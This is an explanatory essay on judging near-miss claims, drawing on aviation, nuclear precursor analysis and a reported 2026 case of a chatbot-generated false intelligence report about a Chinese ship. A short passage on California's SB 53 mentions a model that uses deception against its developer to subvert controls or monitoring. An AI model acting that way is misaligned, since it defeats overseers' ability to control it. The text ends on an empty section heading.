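# Judging claims that a catastrophe nearly happened

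## What it means to say a catastrophe nearly happened

A near-catastrophe claim is a statement that a particular incident, which ended with little or no harm, almost became a particular catastrophe. For example, people might claim that an AI-written report about a Chinese ship almost started a war, that a false missile alarm almost led to a nuclear exchange, or that two airliners almost collided at a runway in Texas. Such claims appear in accident reports, the press and arguments over new laws. They are hard to judge because nobody can examine a catastrophe that did not happen.

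Safety specialists use the term "near miss" for an event that caused little or no harm but could have led to serious harm. For nuclear weapons, the usual term is "close call". The event should be judged separately from claims about what nearly happened. If a pilot shuts down a burning engine and lands safely, that is a near miss, but a newspaper's claim that the aircraft "almost hit the city centre" may well be false.

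### The parts of a claim

The Texas case is useful for learning the vocabulary because investigators documented it thoroughly. On the morning of 4 February 2023, dense fog lay over Austin-Bergstrom International Airport, and the control tower had no surface detection equipment for tracking traffic on the ground. The controller cleared a FedEx cargo plane to land when it was about six minutes away, according to *Air Traffic Control Issues, Lack of Safety Technology Led to Near-Collision* (2024), a release from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The controller then cleared a Southwest Airlines jet to take off from the same runway, assuming it would be gone before the FedEx plane arrived (NTSB, *Runway Incursion and Overflight*), but it was not. The FedEx co-pilot saw the jet at the last second, according to Koenig's *NTSB begins considering probable cause in a near-collision*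 (2024), and the crew broke off the landing. AviationPros' *NTSB Proposes More Training, Tech After Southwest and FedEx Jets Near-Miss* put the closest distance at about 150 to 170 feet. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* lists no injuries among the 131 people aboard the two aircraft.

At the board's hearing, board member Michael Graham said that without the crew's last-minute go-around "we might be having a different discussion today", ABC17 News reported. His remark is a counterfactual, a statement about what would or could have happened had something been different. Its antecedent, the changed condition from which it starts, is that the FedEx crew did not climb away. A causal chain then leads to the catastrophe. The FedEx aircraft keeps descending, the Southwest aircraft is still on the runway or just above it, the two touch, and people die. A barrier is anything that could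 stop the chain at one of its steps, whether a person, a rule, a device or a circumstance. At Austin, the crew's go-around was the barrier that stopped it. Clear weather would have been another barrier, because the controller could then have watched the runway. Surface detection equipment and direct alerts to flight crews would have been two more, and the NTSB listed the Federal Aviation Administration's failure to require them among the contributing causes.

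How likely a collision seems depends heavily on which change to the events a speaker imagines. "Had the crew not gone around" removes the last barrier, which makes a collision look quite likely but not certain, so Graham's "might" was well chosen. "Had the co-pilot looked out two seconds later" is a far smaller change, and only a reconstruction of both flight paths could show whether it would have led to a collision. "Had the tower had surface detection equipment" makes an uneventful morning more likely. A person can accept one of these counterfactuals about Austin and reject another.

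The picture of a chain with barriers comes from safety science. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) recounts how the psychologist James Reason drew an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. On this view, a near miss is an accident sequence with a few elements missing. One of the paper's examples is the Bangladesh Bank heist of 2016, in which thieves sent fraudulent payment orders for nearly a billion dollars. The barrier was a Deutsche Bank employee who noticed that the thieves had written "fandation" instead of "foundation" and asked about it, which saved roughly $850–870 million.

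Later theorists have found the chain too simple. Nancy Leveson, whose work van Steen and colleagues also review, argued that accidents come from a system's failure to enforce its safety constraints rather than from a series of separate breakdowns. The Austin incident gives her some support, because the missing equipment was a standing condition rather than an event in a sequence of mistakes that morning. But a near-catastrophe claim is about how one incident could have led to one outcome, so a reviewer still has to write down some chain. The sensible response to Leveson is to include standing conditions in that chain.

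### Two meanings of "close"

In ordinary speech, people use "close" and "almost" in two senses without distinguishing them. They may mean that a small change would have brought about the other outcome (closeness in distance), or that the other outcome was likely (closeness in probability).

An outcome can differ only slightly from what happened and still have been very unlikely. If a six-digit lottery draws 482915, the owner of ticket 482916 missed winning by one digit. But the ticket's chance before the draw was one in a million, the same as every other ticket's, and the owner has no more reason than before to buy another. Similarly, every oncoming car on a two-lane road passes within a couple of metres, and a slight turn of the wheel would cause a head-on crash. Nobody reports a near miss each time, because drivers hardly ever make that turn.

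A catastrophe can also be probable for a while without coming close to happening. Suppose forecasters give a hurricane a 70% chance of hitting a city, but two days before it is due to arrive, it turns and passes 400 kilometres offshore. By the time it passes the city, no small change would bring it ashore.

Real incidents mix the two, sometimes within one official account. The British Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *30 years of investigating Serious Incidents* (2024) describes a Boeing 737 that left Belfast in July 2017 with its flight computer set to an outside temperature of −52°C instead of the actual 16°C. The engines delivered only 60% of their maximum thrust, and the aircraft lifted off at the end of the runway and struck a 36-centimetre-tall light 29 metres beyond it. It flew on to Corfu undamaged. The investigators wrote that an engine failure at a critical moment could have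 been catastrophic, and that the aircraft had been able to climb away only because the ground past the runway was benign and free of obstacles.

The engine-failure counterfactual is mostly about how far the flight was from a crash. One change would have been enough, but engines very rarely fail in any given few seconds. The remark about the ground is more worrying, because crews can mistype a temperature anywhere, and at an airport with a hill or a row of houses past the runway, the same error could have ended in a crash without any further bad luck.

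Psychologists have studied which of these meanings people intend by "almost". In *Propensities and Counterfactuals*, Daniel Kahneman and Carol Varey (1990) distinguished judgements of an outcome's likelihood based on what one knew before the episode began (dispositions) from those based on cues in the episode as it unfolds (propensities). They argued that "almost" requires a strong propensity toward the outcome that did not occur. By this account, an outsider that led a horse race until the last fence almost won, but a favourite that trailed from the start did not.

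The probability of an event depends on when it is assessed. Suppose an announcer reads out a lottery's winning digits one at a time. If a ticket matches the first five, its chance of winning has risen from one in a million to one in ten. If it fails on the first digit and matches all the rest, it also misses by one digit, but it had no chance after the first digit was read. Similarly, the chance of a collision at Austin was tiny on an ordinary morning, but much larger once two aircraft were converging on one runway in fog. Someone who calls the collision "unlikely" and someone who calls it "likely" may only be assessing it at different times.

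Philosophers have a parallel dispute, which they frame in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things could have gone. David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) proposes that "had A happened, C would have happened" is true, roughly, if C holds in the worlds most similar to ours among those where A holds. Kit Fine raised a difficulty in 1975. If President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war, but a world where he presses it and a wire fails is far more like ours than a world in ruins is. Lewis replied in 1979 that such after-the-fact resemblance counts for little or nothing. On his view, the worlds that matter match our history until just before the press, change only as much as needed to get the button pressed, and then follow the ordinary laws. Reviewers would also do well to change only the antecedent and add no extra luck, good or bad.

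Duncan Pritchard (2015), in *Risk*, argued that risk consists in distance between possible worlds, meaning how much the actual world would have to change for the event to happen. He imagined two bombs, each with odds of about fourteen million to one against going off. One explodes if a certain set of numbers comes up in the national lottery. The other explodes only if a series of absurd events occurs, including the Queen spontaneously speaking a sentence of Polish in a public speech. Pritchard held that the lottery bomb is riskier, because it would go off if a few balls fell differently. Many readers share this intuition, but an official with the money to defuse one bomb has no evident reason to choose the lottery bomb, since both are by stipulation equally likely to kill people. A reviewer can use distance to identify which step of the chain was fragile, but it can't replace probability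 as a measure of how much danger there was.

### How official definitions choose between them

The choice matters in practice because authorities have to decide which harmless events to investigate. Civil aviation has the most developed answer. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the rulebook of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), defines a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". A note in the annex, which the AAIB quotes, adds that an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result". An older wording, "an accident nearly occurred", survives in *Important definitions taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's investigators, the BAAI. ICAO thus replaced "nearly", which has two meanings, with one of them, high probability. *ICAO severity classifications for occurrences*, from the Dutch air traffic control organisation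 LVNL, keeps "nearly occurred" for the top class and has a lower class for events where an accident "could have occurred".

"High probability" is still vague, and in 2020 ICAO added a test, which the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying serious incidents based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) explains. The investigator first considers whether the incident could credibly have escalated to an accident. If so, the investigator looks at the defences that remained, leaving out those that had already failed. The remaining defences count as effective if there were several and all of them would have had to fail together for an accident to happen. They count as limited if there were few or none, or if only providence prevented the accident. The incident is serious only if an accident was credible and the remaining defences were limited.

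The scenario must be the most credible one because otherwise, the bureau observes, every incident would be classed as a catastrophe. When one engine of a twin-engine jet fails in cruise, the credible consequence is a diversion to another airport, so the event is an ordinary incident. When two aircraft on a collision course pass within 100 feet of each other and air traffic control notices only at that point, the defences were limited. If both aircraft had carried collision-avoidance systems and the pilots had followed their instructions, the defences would probably have been effective.

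Austin is a clear case by this test, because a collision was credible and the only remaining defence was a glimpse through fog. Hong Kong's investigator, AAIA, includes near collisions requiring an avoidance manoeuvre in its list of typical serious incidents. The test doesn't give a numerical probability, though, and counting defences is only a stand-in for one. One very reliable barrier can protect better than three that the same fog would defeat, which is why, under the Australian guidance, investigators should weigh the robustness of defences as well as their number.

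The European Union's cybersecurity law, the *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), uses a broader definition. Article 6 defines a near miss as any event that "could have compromised" data or services but was prevented or "did not materialise". It sets no minimum likelihood and no limit on how many other things would have had to go wrong. Read literally, the definition covers a phishing email that a filter deletes as well as the Bangladesh payment orders. This does little harm in practice because the directive makes reporting near misses voluntary.

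For AI, the most widely used terms come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) use "AI incident" only for events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. Every near miss is therefore a hazard, but hazards also include AI-related risks that have not yet produced any event.

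"Could plausibly" is a broad standard. The OECD runs a monitor that sorts news stories by these definitions, and in *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* the monitor's software classed a policy proposal as an AI hazard because strikes could plausibly lead to severe harm. The explanation is AI-generated, and the site carries a warning not to take it as the OECD's official view, but the example is still a reason to be wary of quoting such labels as evidence. A database listing an event as an AI hazard shows only that a person or program could imagine how it might lead to harm, whereas an aviation authority classing an event as a serious incident is a substantial reason to think an accident was likely.

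### Which AI reporting rules cover events without harm

Few AI laws require anyone to report a near miss. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which Article 3(49) defines as those that result in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A system that almost causes a death doesn't meet this definition. The duty also covers little so far. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 55, which covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, already applies, but it also uses the term "serious incident".

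California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Three of its four categories require actual harm. Even the theft of a model's weights, the files that hold what it has learned, counts only if harm follows. The fourth category requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, identify this clause as the act's only trigger that works without confirmed harm, but they also write that no binding AI framework mandates near-miss reporting. The two statements are consistent if the clause is read as covering one kind of warning sign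 rather than near misses in general.

New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 counted certain harmless events, such as the escape of model weights or a critical failure of controls, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Later amendments rewrote much of the act on the Californian model. The act is not yet in force. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027.

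So people mostly learn about AI near misses in other ways. In July 2026 the High Court in London recorded that submissions for the Crown Prosecution Service had cited two legal authorities that do not exist, possibly the product of generative AI. An opinion piece on Apolitical, a website for public servants, describes this as a near miss. The false citations passed from one document to another and went uncaught through the permission stage, but someone caught them before the main extradition hearing. The service then reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer. The author objects that this review shows whether one person repeated the error, but not whether colleagues could still make it.

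Other industries collect such events on purpose. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine US safety-critical industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare. Unlike the OECD, they count near misses as incidents. Their main argument for collecting near misses is that they are so common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so an authority that records only harmful events loses most of its data. British aviation offers some support. In the AAIB's figures for commercial and emergency-service flights from 2003 to 2023, 42% of investigations of incidents and serious incidents, which involved no deaths, led to safety recommendations (116 of 279), compared with 52% of accident investigations (65 of 126).

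Wei and Heim suggest that governments and industry bodies consider letting employees, users, outsiders and citizens report AI near misses, either through a separate channel or the one used for harmful events. Near-miss reporting systems are usually voluntary, and researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because it does not regulate airlines. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar system for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and guard technical details, would be more willing to take part. In the published version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2026) counted four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China,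 the EU, California and South Korea.

Gomez and colleagues address the narrower question of when an AI incident should trigger an international response. Their framework, which they assessed against the state of regulation in April 2026, uses eight criteria to decide whether to escalate an incident, issue an alert or discard it. A near miss is the eighth criterion and leads to an alert, which means that countries share information or offer support. The framework escalates help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights and loss of developer control immediately, before it reaches the near-miss criterion, whether or not harm has followed.

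The framework was tried on ten cases. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million authentication tokens. Little harm resulted, but it could have been severe if someone had exploited the opening, and the case received an alert. An alleged ricin plot that Indian authorities disrupted was marked "discard" because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

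Under the near-miss criterion, an assessor must decide whether a "closely averted" incident has revealed a failure mode that affects other systems or jurisdictions. "Closely" is undefined, and the rest of the criterion concerns how far the weakness extends. A shared weakness is a reasonable basis for warning others, but an alert under this framework would not establish that a catastrophe had been probable.

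Gomez and colleagues also point out that for most kinds of AI incident, the developer holds almost all the early evidence and has the least institutional incentive to report it. No definition removes this difficulty. An investigator at Austin could draw on two crews, a control tower and two intact aircraft, while someone reviewing an AI near miss will often have only what the company chose to publish.

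## Establishing the facts and stating the claim

The claim that an AI-written report about a Chinese ship almost started a war comes from a single news story with unnamed sources. A reviewer can still begin by establishing what people have reported, then stating the claim precisely enough that evidence could count for or against it.

### What CNN's sources said

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) was published by CNN on 18 September 2026. It described an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

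Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the error and the use of AI, and called off the operation.

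Different people vouched for different parts of this account. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) kept CNN's attributions. Four sources said the military had planned to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and "another source", who may have been among the four, said military planes were in the air. Only one source called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

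Four unnamed people may not be four independent witnesses. If one of them helped to plan the operation and told the other three about it, CNN had only one witness. Some retellings also made it unclear who had said what. Ynetnews reported that all four sources described the boarding party and the planes, while TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* attributed the two quotations to two different people.

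CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The cargo is the more serious unknown because it affects how unusual the chatbot's error was. Some industrial goods, such as certain pumps and high-strength metals, have both civilian and nuclear uses, and experienced analysts can disagree about them. The error would be much stranger if the ship carried furniture than if it carried goods like these, which people also misjudge.

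The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's request for comment. A reviewer should record this as silence, not as a refusal or a denial.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, responded by writing to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to demand investigations by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they referred to "a public report on an aborted military interdiction operation" and a "potential AI-hallucination". Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and may know more than he can say. But the letter cites public reporting and adds no evidence of its own, so it can't serve as a second source for CNN's story.

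Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia mentioned the ship in a letter to President Trump mainly about his own use of chatbots. They wrote that the episode "could have easily precipitated a war with China" and asked for a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

### How the headlines changed the claim

CNN's headline called the episode a "close call". Schuler (2026), writing for a shipping news site, claimed only a near interception in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Other outlets went further on the same day. Raw Story published *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) little more than an hour after a Californian television station posted CNN's text. Its first sentence said the chatbot had nearly dragged the United States into "a shooting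 war with China". Campbell's (2026) headline, *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, made the United States the side that would have started the war.

The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* gave the most extreme version. Its opening sentence cites CNN for the claim that the report "almost started World War III". The article later quotes the source's actual words, "almost started a war".

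News reports exaggerated details as well as headlines. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) turned the one source who spoke of war into "insiders". TechRadar's headline turned components of a weapons programme into "nuclear arms on board". NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* has war in the headline, but apart from quoting CNN's source, the article claims only that an operation "could have triggered a diplomatic crisis". A few writers still expressed doubt, as with the "if true" in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

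All these articles derive from CNN's, so a reviewer should count them as one source. When they disagree, the reviewer should use the earliest version that says who claimed what.

### Three claims in one slogan

"AI almost started a war" contains at least three claims: that the boarding nearly went ahead, that a boarding would have led to shooting, and that the shooting would have led to war. Writing out this causal chain shows how much evidence supports each claim.

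| Step | Did it happen? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misidentifies the cargo | Reportedly | CNN's sources, though the true cargo is unknown |
| The analyst circulates the finding as a standard intelligence report | Reportedly | CNN's sources |
| The military plans to intercept the ship | Reportedly | Four sources |
| Armed personnel prepare to board and planes are in the air | Reportedly | Two sources for each |
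| US forces board the ship | No, because officials checked the report | Inference from the preparations |
| Someone opens fire | No | Comparison with other operations at sea |
| The United States and China go to war | No | One source's remark and CNN's comment that an operation could have spiralled |

The first claim is fairly well supported if CNN's sources are right. But preparing an operation doesn't mean approving it, and armed forces prepare many operations that they never carry out. The planes are also weaker evidence than they seem. By June the US military had been blockading Iran for more than 60 days, according to Associated Press' *Disabled oil tanker received dozens of warnings before US opened fire* (2026). If the blockade had already begun when the report circulated, planes may have been flying near merchant ships anyway. But forces already stopping ships could also have carried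 out a boarding at short notice.

Two operations from the same year offer mixed evidence on the second claim. Harvey (2026) reported in *What we know about the US seizure of a Russian-flagged oil tanker* that US forces boarded the tanker in January although Moscow had sent a submarine to escort it, and that Russia condemned the boarding. In June, a US aircraft fired into the engine room of a Palau-flagged tanker that had ignored dozens of warnings. Indian officials said that three Indian sailors died, and India lodged a "strong protest". So stopping a ship can get people killed, but firing on a merchant crew is very different from two navies firing at each other.

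Almost no evidence supports the third claim. The source who said "almost started a war" may have known a great deal about the planned boarding, but nobody in the American military could have observed what Beijing would have done next.

A reviewer could therefore replace the slogan with a narrower statement: "Had officials not re-examined the report shortly before the operation, US forces would probably have boarded a Chinese ship on false grounds, causing a serious dispute with China." The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* takes roughly this view. It says a boarding would "almost certainly" have sparked a significant diplomatic incident, but adds that since officials caught the error in time, it was "merely a misuse of resources". That phrase fairly describes the actual harm, but it shouldn't be taken as a measure of the danger.

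### How near it was, and whether AI was the cause

People who repeat the slogan usually treat two counterfactuals as one. The first is what would have happened if nobody had checked the report. It keeps the chatbot's error but removes the check that stopped the operation, so it helps us judge how close the boarding came to happening. The second is what would have happened if the analyst had not used AI, which helps us judge whether AI caused the danger at all.

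One question can have a worrying answer when the other does not. Suppose an analyst working by hand had made the same mistake and circulated it in the same format. The boarding would have been just as close to happening, but AI would not have contributed to it. Or suppose only a chatbot could have made the mistake, but three more teams had to verify the cargo before anyone could board. AI would then have caused the danger, but the danger would never have been very great.

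The ship case has better evidence of how close the event came to happening. CNN's sources described preparations and a late check, which both bear directly on whether the boarding would have gone ahead. They also said that the chatbot misidentified the cargo, which puts AI in the chain of events. But to say that AI made the difference, a reviewer must also know what the analyst would have written without it. The analyst might have read the manifest correctly, or might have made the same mistake more slowly. Without a tool that could search so much material, the analyst might never have looked into this ship.

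American intelligence had made a similar mistake long before chatbots. In 1993 US officials insisted that the Chinese ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection found none. The case shows that false intelligence about a Chinese cargo can arise without AI, though it doesn't show that AI was harmless in 2026. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster", which suggests that AI speeds up a familiar kind of error. That speed could matter a great deal if it leaves less time for someone to notice the error.

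"Had the analyst not used AI" is also ambiguous, because the analyst used a chatbot twice. The first use produced the error. The second made the error look like ordinary intelligence, which may be why officials trusted it for so long. It may be more useful to ask what would have happened had the report stated that a chatbot identified the cargo than to ask about either use. That statement would have changed only one line of the report, and officials who read it might have checked the cargo before anyone planned a boarding. If so, a labelling rule would have removed most of the danger without banning chatbots.

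AI's role can also remain in dispute after the first answers are reported. After a US missile strike killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school, many critics suspected AI. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people instead. Yet six months later, the senators' letter about the ship still cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike in Minab, where the school was located. The two accounts may be compatible, since a person can fail to update the data that a machine uses. A reviewer can avoid choosing between them by writing "AI was one of the causes" and naming the others.

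### Six tests for a counterfactual

Historians and political scientists have long argued over what would have happened if a leader had died or a message had arrived. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for judging how plausible such arguments are. Failing a test shows where an argument is weak, though passing all six doesn't prove the counterfactual true.

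The first test is clarity, which requires a counterfactual to specify both its antecedent and its outcome. "AI almost started a war" has no antecedent, and its outcome is vague. The Correlates of War project, whose data many political scientists use, counts a conflict between states as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths within a year. By that standard, a gunfight on deck that killed ten people would be a disaster but not a war. "Had nobody re-examined the report, US forces would have boarded the ship" easily passes the test because it specifies both the antecedent and the outcome.

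The assumptions that link the antecedent to the outcome must also be consistent with each other and with the antecedent, which Tetlock and Belkin call cotenability. This is a problem for the war claim. The counterfactual removes one check on the report but adds another, because US forces who boarded the ship would have searched it, and the search would probably have shown that there were no nuclear components. Anyone who thinks war would have followed must assume either that the shooting started before the search or that the dispute kept growing after the Americans had discovered their mistake. Both are possible, but the slogan leaves this assumption out.

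The "no AI" counterfactual also has a cotenability problem. If the analyst turned to a chatbot because there was too much to read, an analyst without the chatbot would still have too much to read, so the counterfactual can't assume an analyst with all the time and material needed to get the cargo right.

Tetlock and Belkin's third test, the minimal-rewrite rule, is to change as few well-established historical facts as possible. "Had the officials not looked again" seems to alter one decision on one day, but how small that change is depends on why they looked. If somebody happened to get suspicious, the check could easily not have happened. If the rules require a second look before every boarding, then removing it means imagining that several people broke the rules, and the boarding was less close to happening than it seems. TechRadar noted that there was no information on which verification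 procedures officials had applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation. For the question about AI, "had this analyst not used a chatbot on this manifest" fits the rule better than "had the US military not adopted AI", which would change much else about the war with Iran.

The fourth test is whether the linking assumptions agree with well-established theory. The claim that a boarding would have caused a diplomatic dispute passes, because governments generally object when foreign forces forcibly board their ships. Theories conflict about the next steps toward war. Deterrence theorists expect leaders of nuclear-armed states to take great care to avoid fighting each other, while theorists of inadvertent escalation describe how a clash can grow even though neither side wants a war. A reviewer who finds the war claim plausible on theoretical grounds should say which theory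 supports it.

The fifth test, statistical consistency, is whether the assumptions fit what usually happens. The war claim does badly on this test. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said its officials had picked the wrong building, partly because of outdated maps, but Beijing rejected that explanation. Violent protests followed, but the two countries did not fight. One case can't show how often such incidents lead to war, but the bombing was a much graver act than a boarding and, by the American account, also came from faulty intelligence.

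The last test is whether the counterfactual has implications that someone could check. The ship case does well here, at least in principle. If the boarding nearly went ahead, there should be an order to the boarding team, a record of who approved the operation, and a cancellation with a time on it. If the planes took off for this operation, the ship should appear in their mission orders. If the chatbot introduced the error, the nuclear components should appear in the analyst's chat log but not in the original intelligence about the manifest. An inspector general with full access could look for all of these, and could also find evidence against the story, for example that no commander had yet approved a boarding.

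American investigators have no similar file that could show whether war would have broken out. Chinese military plans might show how Beijing would have treated the boarding of a merchant ship, but the investigators are unlikely to see them, and the plans wouldn't establish what leaders would have decided.

### Who gains from the claim

Almost everyone who has spoken about the ship has an incentive to make the danger look larger or smaller. A reviewer can use these incentives to decide which parts of an account need the most checking, though they don't prove that anyone is wrong.

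CNN's sources may have wanted to warn the public, slow the spread of AI in the military, or criticise a rival office. Readers cannot tell which, because the sources are anonymous. Someone who risks a career to talk to a journalist has some reason to emphasise the danger. The outlets that repeated the story gained readers from the word "war". Ornedo's article also used the story against Hegseth, who had announced a strategy in January to speed up the military's use of AI. The senators are in the opposition and criticise that strategy in their letter, but they stated the facts more carefully than most headlines did.

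Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quoted analysts who said the episode showed why China and the United States should work together on AI safety. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper. An American mistake that endangered a Chinese ship supports that argument and also makes the United States look bad.

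The Pentagon has the opposite interest. It wants to make AI tools available to about three million personnel, and a boarding that a chatbot nearly caused would be a reason to go slower. If officials comment, they may well stress that the check worked and that nothing happened at sea. Both statements could be true even if the check was unreliable.

People's interests also affect what they say caused the incident. An AI company would prefer to blame the analyst. The analyst's superiors might prefer to blame the chatbot, because that would draw attention away from the officials who prepared a boarding before anyone had verified the cargo. A critic of military AI and a commander with a mistake to explain can therefore both blame the chatbot for different reasons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

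Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, relays an example from CNN. Some long-serving intelligence officials, including people who broadly support military AI, said that the use of AI had put pressure on analysts to produce and share intelligence faster, which made mistakes more likely. The supporters had little to gain by saying so. Their concession makes it more believable that AI contributed to the error, but it has no bearing on whether a boarding would have led to war.

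## Estimating how likely the catastrophe was

A reviewer can estimate the chance that a boarding would have ended in war, even though no archive can show how Beijing would have responded. The figure to aim for is the conditional probability of catastrophe, which is its probability given the failures that did occur, with the remaining barriers free to hold or fail. In the ship case, the reviewer takes the chatbot's error and the misleading report as given, but allows that the officials' late check might or might not have worked.

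American nuclear regulators have spent more than four decades on a method that avoids treating a late check as certain to succeed or certain to fail. People often make one of these mistakes. Someone who says "the system worked" assumes the check was bound to succeed, so there seems to have been no danger, while someone who says "had nobody checked, they would have boarded" assumes it was bound to fail.

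### The nuclear precursor method

A precursor is an event that contains part of an accident's causal chain. In the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to analyse precursors, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme studies precursors to reactor core damage, and its main aim is to estimate the risk from all American plants together.

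In the procedure described in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), plant owners must report certain events, and a contractor compares each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or a failed safety system. This screening removes most reports. In 2024 it removed 141 of 165 and left 24 for analysis, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

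For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the plant. It contains the events that can start an accident, the combinations of equipment failure and human error that could then lead to core damage, and a probability for each. The analysts change the model to match the event:

1. If a component failed, they set it to "failed".
2. If a component worked, or nobody needed it, they leave its ordinary chance of failing in place.
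3. They calculate the probability of core damage without any repairs by the crew.
4. They add the repairs and workarounds that the crew could realistically have managed, and calculate again.
5. They vary the doubtful inputs to see how much the answer changes, and other analysts check the work.

Step 2 is the least intuitive. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, calls it the "failure memory approach". Suppose a backup generator fails to start once in twenty attempts. If it starts during an emergency, the analysts still enter 0.05 as its probability of failure, because it might not have started. If they entered zero for everything that worked, they would calculate a zero chance of catastrophe for every near miss, because something worked in each one.

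In March 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to a tray of cables while using a candle to look for air leaks, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems. Workers cooled it with other equipment, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out how easily this could have failed. No rule required the warehouse to stock the spare parts, the substitute pumps had been tested less thoroughly than safety equipment, and a single mistake could have used up the little time available. In 1982 the NRC put the chance of core damage at 39% if another fire disabled the same amount of equipment.

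If a plant loses outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that loss. If a pump was broken for a month but nothing started an accident, they calculate how much the broken pump raised the probability of core damage during that month, because an accident would also have needed a trigger. The same distinction is useful for AI. The false report about the ship was a trigger, whereas a habit of circulating AI-written intelligence without a label is a standing condition. Its danger depends on how long the habit lasts and how often someone makes a serious mistake.

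The NRC sorts the results by size:

| Category or event | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Precursor | at least 0.000001 (one in a million) |
| Important precursor | at least 0.0001 (one in 10,000) |
| Significant precursor | at least 0.001 (one in 1,000) |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | 0.006 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | 0.3 |
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | 0.4 |

For events that start an accident sequence, the lowest threshold can be higher at some plants, so that routine shutdowns don't count as precursors. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress, and its list up to July 2024 contains none later than Davis-Besse. Even a significant precursor may have had a 99.9% chance of ending without core damage. Few people would say such an event "almost" became a meltdown, but a regulator has good reason to take it seriously because a meltdown would be so bad.

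### Davis-Besse, step by step

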